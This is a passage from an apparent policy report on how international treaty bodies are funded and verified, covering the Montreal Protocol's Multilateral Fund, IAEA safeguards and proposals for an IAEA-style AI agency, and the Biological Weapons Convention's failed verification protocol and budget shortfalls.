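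Donors had a good case for paying less, since the fund was carrying over $335 million. But the unspent money does not prove that the need was small, because the Executive Committee began discussing its cost rules for HFCs in 2017 and agreed most of them only in December 2024, which probably held up some budgeted projects. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates thought the new sum too low for the next three years, when developing countries must finish phasing out one group of chemicals while cutting HFCs. The panel's estimate gave donors and developing countries a common set of figures to argue over, but donors did not have to follow it.

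Donors divide the new money using a scale based on the UN's. Developing countries owe nothing, so the other countries' percentages rise to total 100%. China is exempt even though its share of the UN's regular budget is 20%. In the 2021–2023 scale, published in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex*, Australia's share rose from 2.21% on the UN scale to 3.63%, and it owed $17.2 million for the three years. At the same percentage, it would owe about $13.1 million of the $360 million agreed in Kigali.

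The United States, Japan and Germany have paid the most over the Fund's lifetime, but the Fund has never received everything it was owed. In 2004 the parties noted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/37* that some donors had never paid, or had paid less than one year's share. Many of the countries in arrears had been part of the Soviet Union and had become much poorer since its collapse. The Fund has no penalty for non-payment comparable to losing a vote in the General Assembly, and it has worked for over thirty years because the largest donors mostly paid anyway.

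The Secretariat and the treaty's meetings depend on a separate and much smaller trust fund, with a budget of $5.8 million for 2027. Under current plans, the fund's cash will fall below its required reserve by 2031. Delegates in Bangkok blamed parties that had not paid their assessed contributions. The UN has the same problem on a larger scale. In Kigali, delegates agreed to try shortening one annual meeting from five days to four.

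### Panels that include the engineers

Three expert panels advise the parties. One assesses the state of the atmosphere, another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and the third is the technology panel that estimates the Fund's needs. They publish full assessments every four years and answer specific questions in between. Governments choose the questions but, unlike at the IPCC, do not approve the answers line by line.

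The technology panel has 19 members and draws on more than 150 volunteer experts, many of them from companies that make or use the chemicals. This risks bias, but they also know which uses a factory can give up and when. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave the panel much of the credit for the treaty's success. He argued that its experts kept finding that firms could cut back faster than governments had assumed, and that the experts also helped solve the problem by working on it together. Parties could then tighten the schedules with some confidence that industry would keep up.

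The panels can also report that a problem has no solution yet. In July 2026 the technology panel's fire experts told the parties that supplies of halon 1301, which protects aircraft engines and cargo holds, will probably run out around 2035, but aircraft now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. Governments discussed this and put it off until 2027 at the earliest.

### When a country breaks the rules

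Each party reports its own production and trade, and no international inspectors visit its factories. If the figures show a breach, or a party admits to one, a committee of ten governments asks for an explanation and works out a plan with deadlines for the country to return to compliance. The full meeting of parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

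Parties have strongly preferred to help countries comply. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, the parties restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. The parties first suspended a country's trading rights in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early group of replacements for CFCs.

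Self-reporting alone would be a weak form of verification, but scientists can check countries' reports by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, which countries had reported as almost eliminated, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used other measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

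The check on countries' reports has gaps. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, are still higher than those reports can explain. In Kigali, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Some possible host countries worried about legal liability and control over their data.

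### Why countries joined

As with the IPCC's budget, each country could have left others to bear the cost of protecting the ozone layer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett tried to explain why they did not. He argued that because there is no world government to force states to keep a treaty, a treaty lasts only if each state does better by joining and complying than by staying out. In his account, the trade restrictions and the Fund together allowed the Montreal Protocol to meet this condition.

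An invented case shows how. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country $30 million a year more than it gains from its own cuts. It also earns $100 million a year from trade in CFCs and products containing them, spread evenly among other countries. Let *s* be the share of those countries that have joined the treaty. If the country stays out, it loses its trade with members, worth 100*s*. If it joins, it bears the $30 million and loses its trade with outsiders, worth 100(1 − *s*). It does better by joining when:

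100*s* > 30 + 100(1 − *s*), or *s* > 0.65

The country joins only if *s* is above that threshold, and joining raises *s* for everyone still deciding. If the Fund pays the $30 million, the threshold falls to 0.5. With neither the trade rule nor the Fund, joining costs the country $30 million no matter how many others have joined. The treaty also could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which made it likely that there would be enough early members to draw in the rest.

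A trade ban works only if outsiders believe that members will apply it. Barrett thought the threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they kept trading with outsiders, CFC production could move abroad, and they would lose business without protecting the ozone layer.

Sceptics reply that ozone was an easy problem. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. US producers backed international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that the US would otherwise regulate them alone, and they were well placed to sell the replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country long-run benefits of $3,575 billion, mainly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. It estimated that the same cuts would have brought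 the US $1,363 billion, about 65 times their cost, even if no other country had acted. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, used such figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) to argue that American self-interest explained most of the treaty's success.

This explanation is convincing about why the United States led, but less so about substitutes, because in 1987 industry had none ready for many important uses. DuPont had largely dropped its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely. European producers opposed deep cuts until late in the negotiations. The treaty itself therefore made the problem easier by assuring companies of a market for the substitutes they developed.

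American interests also do not explain why China and India joined. They had cheap CFC technology and growing demand, and they held out for money and access to alternatives to CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992, after the trade restrictions had begun to threaten its car and refrigerator exports. These cases support Barrett, but the restrictions and the Fund came at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

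The Kigali Amendment is a partial test of whether countries will join without a trade ban in force, because its ban on trading HFCs with outsiders does not start until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, allAfrica reported, while the 22 still outside included Algeria, Libya and Sudan. The United States ratified it after manufacturers of the newer refrigerants lobbied for it. So most countries will join before a trade ban takes effect, at least when money is available and industry is willing, though some may have joined early because they expected the ban. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

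Barrett's argument and the easy-problem argument are therefore more compatible than their supporters suggest. The first rich countries joined because the costs were low and the benefits large. The trade rules and the Fund then brought in countries that had less to gain, but the Fund depended on money from the first group.

### What AI has in common with ozone

AI clearly shares one of these conditions, since a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and even fewer can make the advanced chips that train them. Governments could in principle use access to chips as the ozone parties used access to markets. The United States already restricts chip exports, but it does this to slow its rivals and has not offered to lift the controls for countries that accept common rules. A trade rule would be harder to enforce on the models themselves,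 since anyone can copy a published model across a border in minutes.

The other conditions are mostly missing for AI. Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, but a government that limits its most capable AI has no safe substitute that does the same job. Some AI companies have asked for regulation, but none stands to profit from a phase-out as DuPont did. The US could also gain by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, whereas a country that restrains its AI developers alone may fall behind economically and militarily. Many people doubt that governments should limit AI at all, because they expect its benefits to be very large. Few people had that doubt about CFCs once substitutes were available.

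AI also has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which mixes every country's emissions and lets scientists in one country detect cheating in another. Training a model leaves no such trace, although a very large data centre is hard to hide and uses a great deal of electricity. Governments that wanted to check on one another would probably need records from chip makers and data centres, or on-site inspectors.

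More fundamentally, the Multilateral Fund would be difficult to copy because its technical panel bases its budget estimates on each recipient's promise to cut a known quantity of a known chemical by a certain date. Governments have made no comparable promises about AI. The proposed Global Fund on AI, which is meant to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, therefore has no compliance costs from which to calculate what donors should pay.

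## The International Atomic Energy Agency and proposals for an AI equivalent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not using it to make weapons. It had 180 member states in 2025. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium in member states' nuclear plants, install cameras and seals there, and report to a board of governments. Few international bodies have such powers over their members, so people who want international control of advanced AI often propose an "IAEA for AI".

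### Help in return for inspection

The first plan for controlling nuclear technology was more ambitious than the IAEA, and it failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of these works also attribute the plan's failure to the early Cold War, secrecy and American domestic politics.

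By December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that month, President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal for an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect in July 1957. A country that received nuclear material or equipment through the agency had to accept safeguards, which were declarations, measurements and inspections meant to show that none of it went into weapons.

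Inspectors formally had sweeping rights, but only over projects that the agency had helped with or that states chose to submit. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly supplied reactors to their partners directly, which left the agency with little to inspect. India objected that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help and spare those that already had bombs, and the Soviet Union supported this objection until about 1963.

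The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 greatly widened the agency's reach. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material in peaceful use, wherever it came from. In return they gained access to civilian technology and a promise from the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons, which probably mattered more to many of them.

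West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and expose commercial secrets. The agency therefore agreed to limit routine inspections to "strategic points" in each plant, and the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, are believed to have nuclear weapons, as is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

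### Counting plutonium

A state under comprehensive safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, keeps records of every batch, and reports changes to the agency. Inspectors compare the records with what they find by weighing containers and taking samples. For each plant they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

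A plant that starts the year with 600 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 1,000 kg should have 500 kg left. If it has only 494 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the rough amount from which a state could make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The missing 6 kg might be stuck in pipes, or the records might have overstated how much there was. In a plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 50 kg, enough for six bombs. Accounts alone cannot rule out theft or diversion on that scale, so inspectors also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They aim to check about once a month on material that could quickly be used in a bomb.

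The IAEA can find that a state has broken the rules, but it cannot force the state to comply. When inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, and no country has a veto. It then reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of the five permanent members can veto these measures. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, ten months after the Board referred it, but took no action on Syria, which the Board referred in 2011.

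### The programme inspectors missed

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA emergency powers to search the country. Its inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Safeguards had concentrated on declared material and gave inspectors little chance of finding undeclared plants.

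The agency first made more use of the powers it already had. Its inspectors began taking swabs of dust to test for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, and it used more intelligence from governments. In 1992 its analysis of samples from North Korea contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the Board referred the country to the Security Council in 1993.

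In May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement under which a state must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take samples. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Brazil, Egypt and Syria are among those that have not.

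### What inspection costs

Members pay for most of the IAEA's inspection work through assessed contributions. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). All but €6 million covers running costs, of which €171.4 million, or 39%, goes to verification. The IAEA calculates members' contributions for safeguards separately, and poorer members pay a reduced rate.

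Since the mid-1980s the largest contributors have mostly insisted on zero real growth, meaning that the budget may rise only with inflation. The main exception came in 2003, when members agreed an increase of about a tenth, largely for safeguards. For 2026 and 2027 the secretariat again asked only for inflation, estimated at 3.8% a year, and members refused even that. They kept the budget at exactly its 2025 level. The loss grows in the second year:

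2026: €442.1 million × 0.038 ≈ €16.8 million

2027: €442.1 million × (1.038² − 1) ≈ €34.2 million

Over the two years, the agency loses €51 million in purchasing power, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high. Its members can cite strained national budgets, and the secretariat found €4.4 million in savings, but inspectors cannot count plutonium much faster to make up for a tighter budget.

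The agency asks donors to fund what its regular budget does not cover. For verification in 2026, it wanted another €51 million from them, or 23% of its planned spending on that work. It relies on donors much more for nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. The regular budget provides €7.3 million for this, and the agency hoped to raise €43 million more.

The agency funds help with civilian technology, the other half of the original bargain, mainly through a separate voluntary fund. It proposes a share for each member, but no member has to pay it. For 2026 the agency expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation, including donations outside the fund, and planned to spend the largest share on health, such as cancer treatment. Members therefore have to pay for the inspections that rich countries most want but can choose whether to pay for the help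 that attracted many poorer countries, an arrangement developing countries have long complained about.

Even so, the IAEA's finances are much healthier than those of the UN itself. The agency ran short of cash in 2023, but members paid enough in 2024 for it to recover. It is also among the few international bodies that the US administration signalled it would keep funding. Even with flat budgets, its safeguards still give powerful governments information about their rivals that they could not easily get elsewhere.

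### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years, because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites on 22 June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left the country two days later.

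The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency's own yardstick shows why it wanted to find this material:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

With further enrichment, this would be enough for about ten bombs. Iran says its programme is peaceful. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. A September arrangement in Cairo to restore access collapsed after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which Russia and China consider invalid. The Board pressed Iran again in a resolution on 20 November (IAEA, 2025), and Iran then declared the Cairo arrangement void.

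Early in 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran to advise on verification. The talks failed, and attacks on several countries in the region followed, according to his March statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026). A later Board resolution again called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance so that Grossi could give assurances that its declarations were correct and complete (IAEA, 2026).

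Before the war, inspectors had measured Iran's stockpile, found traces that Iran could not explain, and reported both to governments. Once Iran ended access, however, the agency had no means of its own to restore it, even though Iran's safeguards agreement remains legally in force.

Iranian officials argue that cooperation did not protect Iran, since it had admitted inspectors and was still attacked by Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Supporters of the strikes answer that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need and obstructed inspectors for years. Either way, other governments may now wonder whether the information they give inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. In June, Grossi told the Board that the conflict had harmed the safeguards system itself (IAEA, 2026).

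### Who wants an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA in 2023. Altman returned to the idea at a staff meeting in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Under this plan, developers could continue their research but would have to accept international inspection and safety limits once a model passed a certain level of capability. Altman preferred this to merging the leading laboratories, and he rejected letting one company get far enough ahead to stop its rivals. He also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind.

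In an August 2026 essay, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed an international organisation with features borrowed from nuclear institutions, Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported. His other models were climate agreements and aviation safety, according to Черкесова's *Билл Гейтс предложил создать организацию для контроля ИИ*. At a September meeting with Pope Leo XIV in Paris, French president Emmanuel Macron called for an international organisation to regulate AI, according to Life.ru's *Макрон испугался мощного ИИ и предложил создать глобальный контроль за ним* (2026).

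The same month, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, said in an interview published by Lrytas that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (*Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). She said this would not be difficult because everyone now knew that AI was a problem. She also said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future.

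In November, António Guterres, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, asked the Security Council for common methods of evaluating and verifying AI risks, with independent oversight. He said people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because the makers of these technologies are accountable for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the IAEA has much weaker powers to hold reactor builders to safety standards than to check that states are not building bombs. Its safety standards do not bind most members, and its safety experts visit reactors by invitation.

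Grossi, whom Argentina nominated for the same UN post in November 2025, is sceptical. He asked how anyone could put what happens in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and pretend to govern it, according to РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He would rather agree on some common criteria and work with the leading companies on minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

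### Chips as the new uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the idea. It proposes an International AI Agency that would both share the benefits of AI and monitor its most powerful systems. Under a separate agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards. This is the same bargain as in 1957, applied to chips instead of reactors.

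Inspectors would have physical chips to count. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and inspectors would make random checks that chips were in their registered locations. They could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with a secret training run, but the challenge would not reveal what the chip was computing.

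The chip supply is in one way easier to control than the nuclear supply, because it is concentrated in fewer companies. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The largest data centres would also be hard to hide, since Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

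Inspectors would still need to know how much computing is dangerous. Belfield starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model, which several governments had used in rules or drafts. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model with:

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations

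This is an eighth of the threshold, so the developer would not have to report it. Physics largely fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, and the IAEA has used the same 8 kg since the 1970s. An AI agency would have to either test what models can do or keep lowering its threshold, which would bring in more companies each time. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less convincing if algorithms improved enough or developers could spread training across many sites.

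Copying is a worse problem. Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that a kilogram of plutonium that leaves one store must turn up in another. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no loss. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy said a comprehensive ban on AI would be technically almost impossible to verify, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. His objection applies much more strongly to a general ban on AI than to checks on a few very large data centres.

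### Inspecting the leaders

The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors in Japan because the Japanese government has accepted safeguards and requires its companies to comply. The fact that private companies lead AI development therefore matters less than many critics of the nuclear comparison suggest. The limits that West Germany and Japan won also show that negotiators can protect some commercial secrets. AI companies might still resist inspection more strongly, since an inspector who sees how a company trains its models could give away information worth billions of dollars.

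The greater difficulty is that an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the states the NPT exempted. The treaty let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons and required inspections mainly in other countries. An AI agency that did not inspect American and Chinese data centres would miss most of the activity it was meant to monitor.

Powerful countries have sometimes accepted inspection. Chemical weapons inspectors visit both the United States and China. From 1988, American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile bases under a series of treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026. Those officials counted missiles that their governments had agreed to limit. The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI that inspectors could verify, though they do have an arrangement on AI incidents.

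Governments do share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful system or terrorists using one to make a biological weapon. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. AI may lack this condition, because governments disagree about how great the danger is, whereas Eisenhower did not need to be persuaded that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous. The Otago Daily Times article *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* reported that President Trump played down the risks of AI in September 2026, shortly before Guterres warned of them.

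The offer of chips might not persuade China to join either. China is building its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls, and might see the scheme as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Poorer countries could object, as India did in the 1950s, to a group of advanced states setting conditions for everyone else.

### The case for starting small

Supporters of an AI agency reply that the IAEA also looked weak in 1957, when it had few plants to inspect and a superpower opposed its safeguards. It began comprehensive inspections only after the NPT, and gained adequate powers to look for hidden plants only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Belfield likewise proposes that an AI agency start with joint model tests by national institutes, then develop standards, and only later try inspecting data centres.

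This history supports starting early, but it also shows how slowly the agency gained its powers. Twenty-four years passed between the Baruch Plan and the NPT's entry into force, and six between the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program and the Additional Protocol. AI models, by contrast, now change substantially within months. Crises also did not always strengthen the agency. Both superpowers wanted the NPT, and after 1991 no major power wanted another Iraq. The Iranian crisis, however, has divided the permanent members of the Security Council and left inspectors with less access than before.

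Money would probably not be the main obstacle to an AI agency. Belfield expected leading training runs to cost billions of dollars each, many times the €171.4 million in the IAEA's 2026 regular budget for verification worldwide. Even a small agency could train inspectors and test its methods before a crisis made governments willing to use them. The IAEA, for example, already had experienced staff to send to Iraq in 1991. But the IAEA had earlier found nothing wrong at Tuwaitha while Iraq was working on a bomb there. A weak AI agency could give governments the same false reassurance unless its reports stated plainly which data centres and models its inspectors had not been allowed to see.

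## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans countries from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. By September 2025 it had 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it makes no exception for great powers. But it has no inspectors and no organisation of its own, only a support staff of four.

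### A ban without inspectors

The ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Parties also had to destroy any weapons they held. They may not help anyone else acquire such weapons, and they must take measures to prevent their own citizens and companies from making them. In return, they promise to share biological science and equipment for peaceful uses.

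A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council did not adopt Russia's draft resolution.

The treaty lacks inspectors largely because the Soviet Union would not accept them and the United States did not insist. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, and his advisers thought germ weapons had little military value. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme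 only in 1992.

Since 1987, parties have been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Even in the record year, only 113 did so, and nobody checks whether the reports are true.

### The failed protocol

In the early 1990s, parties asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures and concluded that none would be enough alone, but that some could be useful in combination. In January 1995, governments began negotiating a binding protocol, and by spring 2001 the chair, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text.

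The draft protocol to the convention would have created an international organisation with its own staff. Countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. The staff would have made short, pre-announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would decide what they could see. If one country accused another of a breach, the organisation could have sent investigators.

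In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States would not accept the draft verification protocol even with changes. The talks stopped within weeks. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

The American government argued that visits could not verify compliance because biology is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment and knowledge serve peaceful and military ends. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and its operators can clean it before visitors arrive. Inspectors cannot count germs as they count plutonium, because germs multiply. A single bacterium that divides every half hour becomes, after ten hours:

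2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million bacteria

A cheat therefore needs to divert only a trace, too little for any inventory to show.

The United States also argued that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets. It had the most to reveal because its biotechnology industry and biodefence programme were the world's largest. A drug company's strains and production methods may be worth billions of dollars, and the main American drug industry association opposed routine visits. Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which germs the country could not yet protect its soldiers against.

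Supporters of the protocol, including most of America's European allies, replied that visits would force a government running a large programme to keep false records and would raise its risk of exposure, even if they did not catch every cheat. Britain had held practice inspections at its own sites and concluded that hosts could protect their secrets by controlling access. Supporters also pointed out that the United States, which now called the visits ineffective, had insisted on weakening them.

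The American objections that the visits were too weak and too intrusive could both be true, though some critics thought they contradicted each other. Visits may expose an honest company's real processes yet reveal little about a cheat that has hidden the evidence. The objections were less convincing as a reason to end the talks, because the United States offered no other binding way to check compliance.

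In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American officials had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same. Critics saw this as the kind of work the US wanted to keep inspectors from seeing. The project also supported the American claim that such a plant is easy to hide.

The protocol might have failed even without US opposition. Several developing countries, including China and Iran, wanted exporting countries to relax their controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused.

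### Four people in Geneva

Parties created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006 with three staff, and in 2022 agreed to add a fourth. The unit organises meetings, collects countries' yearly reports, encourages more countries to join and runs a database that matches requests for help with offers. It has no power to inspect laboratories or investigate outbreaks. Each review conference must renew its mandate, as the unit's chief explained at a meeting described in *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023), published by BWPP, a network of non-governmental groups.

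The unit is based in UNODA but receives nothing from the UN's regular budget. Parties pay assessed contributions based on the UN scale, according to UNODA's *Financial Matters*. In 2017 the budget for the unit and the treaty's meetings together was $1,109,500. The total varies with the number of meetings. The United Nations' *2012-2015年《公约》闭会期间方案的费用估计* (2011) had estimated $1,943,400 a year for 2012–2015. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a figure of $1.4 million and noted that an average McDonald's restaurant costs more to run.

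### How small debts stopped meetings

In March 2017 Russia, Britain and the United States warned the other parties that the convention's Implementation Support Unit could pay its staff only until the end of April. The treaty's accounts were $379,557 short, about a third of the year's budget, according to *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. Brazil owed 78.6% of this, or about $298,000, and had rarely paid in full since 2001. Another 51 countries owed less than $100 each.

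Such small debts mattered because the UN had begun to enforce a rule that its offices must have cash before they sign contracts. The unit had no reserve and could not borrow from the UN's reserve. A country that paid in October had met its obligation for the year, but its money came too late to hire interpreters for a meeting in August. Money arrived in time to extend the staff's contracts to December 2017. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a separate treaty with a similar payment system, cancelled the first meeting of its expert group on autonomous weapons, planned for August 2017, for lack of funds.

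In December 2018, late payments cut the BWC's annual meeting from four formal days to three. Delegates used the remaining day for informal talks in a smaller room without interpreters. Arrears stood at about $236,000, and parties were paying on average 90% of what they owed each year, according to BWPP's *The 2018 Meeting of States Parties* (2018). The chair suggested planning for 90% of the budget. Delegates objected that countries that paid in full would then get only 90% of what they had paid for. Brazil, which owed about half the arrears, tried to delete the meeting report's statement that budget constraints had caused the informal day.

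The same meeting created a working capital fund, which advances money when a contribution is late and recovers it when the contribution arrives. By November 2019, voluntary donations had brought the fund to about $275,000, according to BWPP (2019). That would cover three months of the 2017 budget. Parties eventually paid 98.6% of their 2018 contributions, and the chair of the 2019 meeting reported that the finances were more stable. The fund solves late payment but not non-payment, because an advance against a contribution that never arrives shrinks the fund. It also depends on donations, which probably come from governments that already pay on time.

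Parties have since lost more meeting time to politics than they lost to money problems in 2018. In 2024 the group of countries whose turn it was to provide a chair declined to name one, and the annual meeting lasted only part of a day, according to CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024), another of Guthrie's reports. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting that closed on the first day without agreement on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

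### Sixty days to strengthen the treaty

In 2022 the parties set up a Working Group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. They gave it 60 days of meetings over four years and required it to adopt its report by consensus. The group's draft would create a panel to advise on new science, and a separate body with its own fund to help developing countries use biology peacefully. On verification, it mainly proposes another working group, so adopting the draft in full would still not create inspectors.

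The BWC Working Group did not finish in December 2025, which left it three more sessions in 2026. Most governments broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia objected, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August 2026 the United States also questioned references to "legally binding" verification. It had promoted artificial intelligence as a verification tool at an event in December 2025, so it seems more open to checking compliance than to a treaty that requires such checks. Some other governments want every verification measure to be binding.

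Governments also disagreed about who should pay for the cooperation fund. India noted that the plan had originally relied on assessed contributions but had moved to voluntary ones in search of consensus. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa had the opposite problem, because its financial rules make it easier to pay a bill than to give a donation. The United States then objected to money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, which is not a party although all its members are. Every other country that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it probably would not contribute if the EU could not.

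Export controls have divided the parties for decades. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves which sales are safe.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. They were further from a deal than this figure suggests, because the remaining passages contained the hardest political choices and no paragraph counts until parties adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in private. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

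The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and had five days to finish the report. In a video message, Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent science body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A review conference in 2027 will decide what to do with the group's work. If the group fails, many governments may be unwilling to pay for four more years of talks.

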